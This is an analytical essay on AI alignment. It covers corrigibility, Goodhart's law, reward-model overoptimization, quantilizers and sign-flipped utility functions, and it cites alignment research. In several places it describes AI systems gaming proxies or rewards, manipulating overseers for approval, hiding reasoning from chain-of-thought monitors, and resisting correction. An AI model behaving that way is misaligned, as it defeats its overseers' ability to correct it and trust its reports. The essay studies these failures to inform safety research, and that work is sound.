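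His more careful version concerns how a machine treats its own mistakes. An intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that engineers keep revising its reasoning software, and that it often has to cut a search short and answer with whatever it has found. Loosemore argued that when its programmers told it the drip was the product of this sort of error, disaster would follow only if it replied "I don't care". He named the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence of its own fallibility can reopen the question. The doctrine would contradict what the machine knew about itself, and he expected the machine to notice this on its first day.

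The trouble is that evidence can correct a program's beliefs without changing its goal. Suppose the operators of the waterworks with the reversed sign phone to explain that they wanted clean water. The program can accept everything Loosemore says about its fallibility, recheck its chemistry, and reconsider whether river water is the surest way to contaminate the supply. These checks make it better at poisoning the town. Nothing the operators tell it counts as evidence against −U, because −U is a goal and can't be true or false. The program can understand their intention without having a motive to act on it, just as a person can understand what a swindler wants and refuse to hand over any money.

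The programmers could try to supply the motive by telling the machine to do what they mean, but they would have to write that instruction into an early version of the system, and the later superintelligence would inherit whatever they had written. An instruction to adopt the right values once it is wise enough has the same weakness, because somebody must first specify how the machine is to recognise them. A superintelligence could probably work that out, but the programmers need the answer before one exists.

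Part of this reply is out of date, because it assumes that by the time an AI can understand an instruction, it will be too powerful to reprogram. Language models now learn what ordinary requests mean long before they could overpower anyone, so designers can draw on that understanding while they can still retrain the model, instead of defining "harm" from scratch. They still have to train the model to act on what it understands, and Loosemore never answered that part of the reply.

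Loosemore had a better answer to Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that rewires its programmers' brains to win their approval. He asked why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would operate on them first. His objection holds if the machine must consult them before every action, since the surgery would break that rule. But if the machine is trying to maximise approval, Yudkowsky's worry stands, because the surgery would increase it. Much therefore depends on whether designers can build a check that blocks any action that fails it and doesn't become another score for the machine to maximise.

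Loosemore's most useful suggestion is to use a different architecture. He thought the frightening scenarios all assumed a machine that reasons in explicit statements and computes an explicit expected utility. He preferred what he called "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units keep adjusting until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals, like knowledge, would be spread across those constraints, so the failure of any single entry would not bring down the whole system. He counted about seven billion working general intelligences of this kind, all of them human beings, and none of the explicit kind.

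The criticism is fair, but humans are weak evidence of safety because no human has ever been too powerful for all the others to stop. This kind of design also protects against an error in one unit, which its neighbours can outvote, but not against a training process that pushes every unit in the same wrong direction, as a reversed reward does.

His final and least convincing claim is that even the worst-designed explicit reasoner would see the flaw in its own construction and rebuild itself as a safe swarm. The nanny would judge that change by its present goal, so it would have good reason to become a more flexible thinker but none to give up the drip.

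### How large may the first error be?

Loosemore's machine corrects itself because it notices a contradiction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a better reason, which is that the machine wants its overseers to be able to correct it. Researchers call such a machine "corrigible". *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), a critical essay by the researcher Jeremy Gillen, quotes Christiano's argument at length. The argument starts with an agent that has only a rough idea of what its overseer prefers. Even with a rough idea, the agent knows that the overseer would like it to understand better. So it helps to improve its own understanding, and when it designs a successor, it tries to build one that is closer to what the overseer prefers. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same good end, and a set of starting points like this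 is called a "basin of attraction". Christiano compared the agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who needs less care than someone on a balance beam.

This goes against the telephone-number picture of goals, in which nearly right is no better than wrong. If Christiano is right, designers need to get close enough for the agent to cooperate, and the remaining errors can be corrected later. Whether a goal is close enough depends more on what the error affects than on its size. If a computer installs updates over the internet, its owner can repair almost any bad update by sending another, however much of the software the bad one scrambled. The exception is an update that breaks the updater, and one wrong character can do that. Similarly, an AI's large mistake about what its overseer likes may be curable, while a tiny error in its willingness to accept correction is not.

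On an older conception of corrigibility, which Gillen traces to Yudkowsky, engineers would build an AI that somehow understands that it may be flawed. They would have to get that property right in advance, but could then work on everything else by trial and error. On this view, the basin of attraction, within which small errors get corrected, covers the AI's other properties but not corrigibility itself.

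The size of the first error may also matter less than the pace of repair. Let x be the distance between the agent's goal and the intended one. In each round of redesign, people and agent together remove a share r of the error, and the redesign introduces a new error of size d:

x(next) = (1 − r) · x + d

Over many rounds, x settles at d/r. Suppose the basin ends at 5, beyond which the agent stops helping, and that each redesign adds an error of 1. If the team removes half the error each time, an agent that starts at 4 moves to 3, then 2.5, and settles near 2. If the team removes only a tenth, the same agent moves to 4.6 and then 5.14, which puts it outside the basin after two rounds. At that rate, even an agent that started with a perfect goal would leave in the seventh round. The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent stays in the basin only if the team keeps removing enough error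 to make up for what each redesign adds.

Gillen's essay in effect argues that r will collapse. He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship, with only a lake to test it on. The builder soon fixes the leaks and the drag, and the ship then passes every test the lake allows. But the customer wants it to survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust. Nothing on the lake produces those stresses, so trial and error, in Gillen's phrase, runs out of fuel, and the builder needs a theory of waves, salt and wear to know what to strengthen.

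Faults in an AI's goals could surface when its own situation changes. Engineers test it while it has little power and hasn't thought much about itself. Later it has run ten big research projects, helped to redesign itself, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought at length about why it does what it does. Gillen offers human parallels for faults that stay hidden until conditions change. A child may behave well out of habits that please parents and teachers, then drop those habits after finally examining them. Someone may seek the approval of an imagined mentor, then discover with age how easy it is to win arguments against an imaginary person.

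Gillen argues that machine learning makes the problem worse, because the easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. Once the behaviour stops, the engineers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the system to pass the test, and they have lost the behaviour as evidence of a fault. Asking the AI helps less than Christiano's picture suggests, because even an honest AI would be speculating, as the engineers are, about conditions it hasn't met yet. Gillen also considers monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He doubts that it would reveal a fault before the conditions that bring the fault out, and he expects capable systems to be able to weigh the consequences of writing a thought down before they write it.

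Gillen concludes that this way of developing an AI is "near guaranteed to fail". His evidence supports much less confidence. He imagined possible designs and counted the faults that would survive testing, and he concedes that someone looking for flaws may come up with many implausible ones. Readers of the essay questioned his sharp distinction between faults that lie in the future and faults that have already changed what the AI wants. They asked why there couldn't be a stage in between, when the AI runs into a problem and reports it. Gillen granted that some changes might be gradual enough for this, such as changes in the AI's sense of how much its overseer knows. He thought most would be quick, because people who notice that they don't endorse a habit tend to notice all at once. A reader replied that people often take years to drop the habit afterwards, and that those who lose their religion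 usually do so in stages.

Such an AI's reports would be most valuable during those stages, so the speed of the change matters a great deal, but there is almost no data on it. *0. CAST* (2024), a proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, shares Christiano's hope that an almost corrigible system would help its makers finish making it corrigible, but rejects the idea that corrigibility would emerge by itself from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. According to the summary of a podcast interview that Wilbin recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers. Nobody has shown that the basin exists or measured how wide it is.

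### Networks without a utility function

All the dangerous edits described so far damaged something specific: a minus sign, an entry in a table of values, or a rule about accepting correction. A trained network has no such line of code. If Turner is right that reward shapes a network's dispositions without specifying what the network will pursue, then its "goal" is a loose description of billions of weights. Changing a few of them should make the network slightly worse at everything, but no more inclined to poison towns.

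In *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018), Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, commented on a proposal that a self-improving AI should be able to prove, under reasonable assumptions, that a change to itself is good before making it. He agreed that bad changes would be worth worrying about if the AI had a utility function and changes tended to push it in a random direction, but he didn't expect powerful systems to look like that. He thought a bad change to one component would probably degrade the system's performance, and that the system would still be competent enough to notice and undo the change.

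His example came from OpenAI Five, a group of five neural networks that OpenAI (2018) had trained to play Dota 2, a strategy video game between two teams of five heroes. The networks learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against themselves every day. Their reward combined figures that human players watch, such as kills, deaths and the wealth a hero has collected. It also mistakenly included a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. The bots trained with this mistake still beat amateur teams and won two of their first three games against a semi-professional team ranked in the 99th percentile. OpenAI published a chart comparing that training run with one in which engineers had fixed the penalty and several other bugs, and remarked that it was possible to beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

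The chart covers all the bugs together, so it can't show the effect of the penalty alone. There are also reasons to expect that effect to be small. Heroes reach level 25 late, if at all, and the networks discounted distant rewards. In the latest training run, the half-life of a future reward rose from 46 seconds to five minutes. Even at five minutes, a penalty twenty minutes away counts for a sixteenth of its nominal size. The bots could also win without getting near level 25. The forum writer jsevillamol cited the episode against the common view that optimisation magnifies small mistakes in a goal, but called it "hardly conclusive" and suggested the better test of distorting a reward on purpose to find out how much distortion breaks the behaviour.

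Accidental bonuses are generally more dangerous than accidental penalties. An agent avoids an outcome that its designers have penalised by accident, so they lose the difference in value between the best option and the best one left. That loss was small in Dota, but it can be larger. If a typing error at the waterworks lowers the value of clean water from 10 to 0, the treated, tested supply and raw river water both score 0.4, and the machine has no reason to prefer one over the other. An accidental bonus is worse because the agent seeks it out. OpenAI had described such a case before Dota. The mistaken reward didn't slow learning at all, and the agent became very good at something its designers hadn't intended, scoring on average 20 percent higher than human players.

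Some programs work only because two mistakes cancel out. For example, a training algorithm may minimise a score it should maximise, while another line of code reverses the score's sign. An engineer who fixes only one of these mistakes introduces a catastrophic sign error. The natural reply is that the program would then fail immediately and visibly, so the engineer would undo the fix or find the other mistake. This is persuasive for a game bot, but it assumes that somebody tests the new version before it can do any damage, so the argument still depends on which errors stay hidden.

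Shah's newsletter gives two opinions of the level-25 bug. In his comment on the self-improvement proposal, he treats the bug as evidence that serious errors needn't ruin a system. In his notes on OpenAI Five, he calls it "not encouraging for safety" that a version with a serious bug could still learn to beat humans. Both opinions are reasonable. If an error only slightly worsens a system that is already better than most people, nobody has an obvious reason to look for it. The ordering argument relies on errors showing up as crashes and blunders, and a network that performs well despite its errors won't produce many.

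Shah's remedy of noticing and undoing bad changes also has to work repeatedly. If one change in a thousand leaves an error that nobody catches, the chance of at least one such error after a thousand changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, though most of these errors may be trivial. The remedy suits damage to a system's abilities better than damage to its preferences, because a system whose preferences have shifted may not regard the change as an error. Shah said his approach would fail badly if a change drastically altered behaviour. He also left open the danger that part of a system might have its own aims and exploit the bugs, which he thought needed separate research.

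Gillen sees the lack of a written goal as a reason to give up on language models as a route to safe AI. He calls them "a mixed up jumble of beliefs, heuristics, goals and algorithms", and argues that engineers can't work properly on these parts until they can see them separately. He also doubts that the jumble will last. A system that examines its own habits and discards the ones that get in its way could become more single-minded as it improves, so an error that was harmless as one disposition among thousands might matter much more later. This is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, but it shows that Shah's argument has to assume a network stays as loosely organised as it was when its makers last tested it.

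Developers who train a neural network still have to write goals down, and they can get a sign wrong in the code that computes the reward.

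## What happens when a nearly right goal is maximised

Suppose a person values two things, a and b, and the total value is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both come out of a budget of 10. An agent controls the budget, but its designers have given it a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The proxy counts a, which the person does value, but leaves out b.

| Stage | a | b | Proxy score | True value |
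|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Spare budget used up | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| Most of b converted into a | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| Almost all of b converted | 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.6 |

While the agent is using spare budget, the proxy score and the true value rise together, so anyone checking its work would approve. From (8, 2) onwards, it can increase a only by taking from b. The last step in the table adds 1% to the proxy score and destroys more than three times as much true value as the agent had added when that value peaked. An even split of the budget would have had a true value of 3.22. Nothing in the proxy makes the agent use the spare budget first, so the early rise in true value isn't guaranteed, but the agent reaches the same final allocation either way.

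### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A shared resource limit stops all of them from rising at once, and each has a minimum value. The agent's proxy goal omits at least one attribute. The agent may take any route, but it must eventually push the proxy as high as the resource limit allows.

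If such an agent settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase one that counts towards its score. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum might be quite high.

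"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that an agent maximising a proxy that omits something people care about will end up at or below a given level of true value, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that the possible states above any given level of value form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The number of attributes in the proxy makes no difference, so a goal that includes 999 of the 1,000 things people care about still fails if the missing one can fall far enough.

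Diminishing returns are enough to meet the compactness condition if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use. The value gained per extra unit of resource must shrink towards zero as an attribute increases. In the example, each extra unit of a uses one unit of budget and adds only about 1/a to value, so the condition holds. It fails if the person's true value is a + b. The agent then ends at (10, 0), worth 10, which is as good as any other way of spending the whole budget.

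The floor matters just as much. If a law or a physical limit kept b above 0.42, the agent could maximise a and still leave the person better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that recommends online content, is milder in this way. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. If the proxy is the sum of the first two, a maximiser ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two. The total is then 14.1, when the best possible is 20. The users lose a lot, but the loss stops there because reducing diversity below zero wouldn't free any more of the resource.

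The theorem also doesn't cover a goal that includes every variable but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose the proxy is w · ln a + (1 − w) · ln b, where the correct value of w is 0.5. The maximiser then spends 10w on a and the rest on b.

| Weight on a | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

With a weight of 0.6 the person loses almost nothing, and even with a weight of 0.9 they end up better off than at the start. These results depend on the logarithms, but they show why "nearly right" is too vague. It can describe a goal with slightly wrong weights or one that leaves out a value altogether, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. Someone who thinks nearly right goals are harmless may have the first kind in mind, so they and Yudkowsky can both be right about their own cases.

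### Four ways a measure can mislead

Goodhart's law describes what happens to the proxy here. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in distinguishing at least four mechanisms behind the law.

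Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball coach who drafts players by height alone gets good players on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the arithmetic for a score that equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. If both average zero, the expected true value of an option with score s is

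s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance of the true value, an option that scores 10 is worth 8 on average. The buyer is disappointed, but options with higher scores are still better on average, so this noise alone can't make more optimisation harmful.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Longer answers to a question may be better within the ordinary range of lengths, but a system that selects for length ends up with answers too long to be useful. The example with a and b is another case, since increasing a increased value only while there was spare budget. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as the optimiser gets stronger.

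*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as a case where the measure and the goal have no causal link, so changing one may not change the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent, possibly the AI system itself, games the measure on purpose.

### Why rare, large errors decide the outcome

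A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail under strong selection, because selection favours the options on which the proxy is most wrong. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Adult heights have a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while fortunes have a heavy tail, since a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. Formally, a tail is heavy if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

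*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the simplest version of the problem, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. It calculates how well the measure still tracks the goal when only the top-scoring options are kept.

| True goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps improving, though the correlation very slowly fades |
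| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Improves, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Improves, then falls back to the average of an unselected option |
| No lower limit | Power law, with the thickest tail for the worst options | Can get worse without limit |

How strictly one can safely select on a measure depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. If the error is normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula implies that selection can be as strict as one option in about fifty billion before the correlation breaks down. If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A heavy tail on the goal itself can help, though. If extremely good options are more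 common than extreme errors, most of the highest scores belong to extremely good options, and the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

In the third row of the table, the error is independent of the goal, so extreme selection picks something average rather than something terrible. It can pick something terrible only if large errors are more common among bad options than among good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this can happen even when the average and spread of the error are the same at every level of the goal, so you couldn't detect the problem from the usual summary statistics.

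El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past content changes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal. Yet the candidate with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best candidate had a true score of 56,539. They don't present this toy model as strong evidence about real platforms, but it gives a reason to expect trouble from systems that change the people they serve, because this kind of feedback can produce heavy tails.

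### What a KL penalty can limit

Developers of language models have a standard defence against errors in a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The developers also charge the model for moving away from its original distribution of outputs. They measure that movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

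KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the probability of output x before training and P(x) its probability afterwards. Training then maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence, and β sets the price of moving.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing an answer that the reward model overrates by at least a million points, and training raises that chance to 10⁻⁵. The average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10¹³), or 0.0003. The model answers as before 99,999 times in 100,000, so users gain nothing. With rarer and more extreme errors, the model could get as much reward for an even smaller penalty.

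The same trick takes far more divergence if the tail is light. If the chance of an error of size t were e⁻ᵗ, making the million-point error happen once in 100,000 answers would take about 10 units of divergence instead of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit despite the imperfect proxy.

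They tested two open reward models to find out which case applies. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, both on random text and on text written by a language model, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for answers with unusually high scores found none that would make the trick worthwhile. A model that gave the best of these answers 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of the length they used, so no search can cover them all.

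Even if the errors are light-tailed, maximising the reward can fail to select good answers when the error depends on an answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model is right on average at every level of quality and exactly right about very good answers, but noisy about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, because only those can be badly overrated.

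"Catastrophic" in the paper's title means that training ends with a model no more useful than the one it started with. Civilisation-scale harm would also require the overrated outputs to be dangerous, which the theorems do not imply.

### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training optimises a language model too strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could see the proxy scores diverge from the true ones.

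They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β the damage from over-optimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain falls to zero about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

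β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which means that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't give a better gold score at any given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings. Making the language model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, left the peak at almost the same divergence. People who fear that greater capability automatically makes a proxy more fragile would have predicted an earlier peak. But two sizes are few, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might break down once models become capable of manipulating the proxy deliberately. The gold model also can't reveal errors in people's own judgement.

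That experiment dates from 2022. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the newest measurement, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the highest gold score that any amount of selection could reach rose roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the flattening is more certain than its exact shape.

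The flattening is severe, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of ln M by only 40%. Doubling its value at 300,000 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also derived a rule for how far to optimise, in which the permitted divergence grows in proportion to ln M. A smaller limit leaves some of the information from the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their theory assumes normally distributed rewards, which rules out heavy tails. In the experiments, they only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, up to 8,192 per question, and trained no new model against the proxy.

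### How much a safe goal would have to specify

If better data lets an agent safely optimise only slightly harder, a much more capable agent might need an impossible amount of data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much. It considers goals that depend only on outcomes and that the designers fix before the agent learns about its environment.

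Their definition of catastrophe compares a robot that follows a random policy with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal. The first falls over and lies on the floor, useless but harmless, while the second rearranges the world into something people would probably hate. Catastrophe means performance below a threshold somewhere between these two levels, so the danger in their model comes from competence.

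The theorem sets a minimum on the information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of maximising a random goal. The formula divides by p because any one safe outcome may be unreachable, so the goal has to identify many alternatives.

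The bound can be very small or very large, depending on the numbers assumed. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a random goal achieves 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe goal might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach even one terabyte with the same threshold, a random goal would have to achieve less than 2 to the power of minus sixteen trillion. That could be true, because almost every random arrangement of the world would be worthless, but it is an assumption about the world and not part of the proof.

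The theorem also assumes that people's preferences about different outcomes are statistically independent, so an agent that learns one poisoned town is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Learned reward models generalise much more flexibly than that, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment to later work.

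### Quantilizers

An agent that doesn't maximise can get by with a less accurate goal. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The designers choose a base distribution of actions that they trust, such as the actions a human might take in the same position. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

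The safety guarantee follows from this rule. Choosing from the top fraction q can make any single action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, then

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

With q = 0.01, the bound is 100 times the original harm. Suppose that one time in a million, a human operator would do something disastrous that the utility function mistakenly ranks first. A maximiser would do it every time, while the quantilizer would do it at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which action is disastrous. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

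A quantilizer also prevents a failure that a KL penalty allows. In the example with the million-point error, training made a rare answer 10¹³ times as likely, but the penalty barely rose because it averages over all answers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

A hundredfold increase may still be too much. If the operator's actions carry a one in a thousand risk of disaster, the bound allows a risk of up to one in ten. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision carries a one in 10,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand independent decisions is about 10%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it needs an extra assumption about how the harms at different steps are related.

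A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour as the base: a teacher may forget to penalise some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for mistakes like dropping a cup or crashing a car, but less so for slow harms that people cause every day without noticing. A quantilizer that imitates those people could make such harms more likely.

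The limit applies to very good outcomes as well as disastrous ones. If a team of scientists has one chance in a billion of finding a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses their behaviour as its base distribution has at most one chance in ten million. A company that wants superhuman results would therefore be tempted to lower q or choose a bolder base distribution, and both weaken the guarantee. In some settings the loss of performance may be small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) speculates that in one of its examples an agent could give up about 20% of its observed reward and then choose at random from a wide range of winning policies.

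### When a nearly right goal is good enough

Ordinary maximisers with flawed goals can also be safe if they have a reason to stop. Suppose the effort of gaining each unit of a now subtracts 0.2 from the score of the agent that counts only a. If its proxy is ln a, another unit stops being worthwhile at a = 5. The agent leaves b at 2, and the true value is 2.30. If the proxy is a itself, each unit brings a net gain of 0.8 however many the agent already has, so it never has a reason to stop. Diminishing returns in the proxy can therefore protect people. What people value also has diminishing returns, which is why losing b did so much harm.

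A cap on the proxy has a similar effect. An agent that gains nothing from raising a above 8 has no reason to change b. But the broom with the full cauldron also had a capped goal, and it kept working because it was never quite certain that it had succeeded. Caps can also introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to take account of huge losses. They add that capping each reward removes the heavy tail, while capping only the average leaves extreme individual rewards for the agent to exploit.

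Most current systems rely on weak optimisation for protection. Marklund and colleagues call this principle "Goldilocks' law". They proved that, under mild conditions, even a few bits of information about people's preferences can make an agent more useful than a random policy, as long as something limits how hard it optimises. They also say that most known cases of agents exploiting their reward were benign, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the goal. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, and a frozen model may not be maximising any outcome. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when frozen systems are safe.

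The counter-case is strongest for goals that people correct as the work proceeds, and the best mathematics for it comes from the same paper as the omitted-value theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. At (8, 2), another unit of b is worth about four times as much as another unit of a, so the person tells the agent to raise b while still giving weight to a. The agent moves back towards (5, 5), where the true value peaks at 3.22. The person never has to write down a complete goal and only needs to know, at each step, what is now most scarce.

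This requires a cooperative agent. In the worst case, an agent could destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, and the only sure protection would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for a counted one. They also assume that the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does nothing to prevent the corrections. If the agent moves one unit of budget a day from b to a, the person has about a day and a half after (8, 2) to react before things are worse than at the start. If it moves one unit a second, the person has no time to react.

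Corrections also help in the measured setting. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of retraining the reward model during optimisation. If their curve holds at each stage, dividing the same total distance d into k stages adds β · d · ln k to the final score, so ten stages add 2.3 · β · d. Retraining reduces over-optimisation, but it can't remove the ordinary shortfall caused by a noisy proxy.

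### Measuring how much slack a goal has

Researchers could in principle measure most of the quantities that decide this dispute. They could look for the tail of a reward model's error by searching hard for answers it overrates, since random samples would almost never include events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. People could then judge those answers to find out whether large errors cluster among harmful ones. If they do, maximising the reward can cause damage rather than only waste effort. Gold-model experiments can't settle whether errors cluster this way, because the gold model may share the proxy's mistakes.

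The floor for clean air or political freedom, meaning how far it could fall while a system pursued something else, depends on laws, physical limits and other people's power to resist. A reward model contains no information about these. Two companies could train identically flawed systems and face very different risks because only one gave its system control of a power grid.

The most informative experiment would optimise the same slightly wrong proxy with a long series of increasingly capable models, including some that can plan around their overseers. Researchers could introduce the flaw deliberately, by giving a value the wrong weight in some runs and omitting a value in others. If true value peaked at the same divergence across the series, as it did for the two models that Gao and colleagues compared, designers could use the same limit for every model. If each more capable model passed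 its peak earlier and lost more true value afterwards, every new model would need a more accurate goal than the last.

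## How far one changed sign or bit can move a goal

The flawed goals described so far were incomplete or badly weighted, so a machine that pursued them also did what people wanted, up to a point. A sign error instead reverses everything the designers put into the goal, so a more accurate description of what people value leads to a worse outcome. How easily a real fault can do this depends on whether it damages a written utility function, the code that trains a network, or the weights of a trained network.

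### One sign away from torment

Most of the disasters imagined in this debate kill people as a side effect, but some possible machines would do worse. Yudkowsky calls this danger "hyperexistential risk". *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, applies the term to any AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The entry alludes to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a short story in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torture them.

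Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an advanced AI far from any design that would pursue what people value least, so that no simple fault could turn one into the other. Suppose they wrote down V, a utility function that captured exactly what people value. Reversing the sign of a utility function reverses every choice, so an agent that maximises V is one sign away from an agent that maximises −V. Writing V down would also help extortionists, because it would show them which outcome V ranks lowest, and threatening to bring about that outcome is the most effective threat against an agent that cares about V.

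One obvious patch is a decoy. The designers give the agent the utility function U = V + W, where W makes the worst possible event something trivial, such as a slip of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray then reverses U, the agent fills the universe with slips of paper. Everyone still dies, but nobody is tortured. With invented numbers, the scores look like this:

| Outcome | V | U = V + W | −V | −U | −V + W |
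|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies, paperclips everywhere | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
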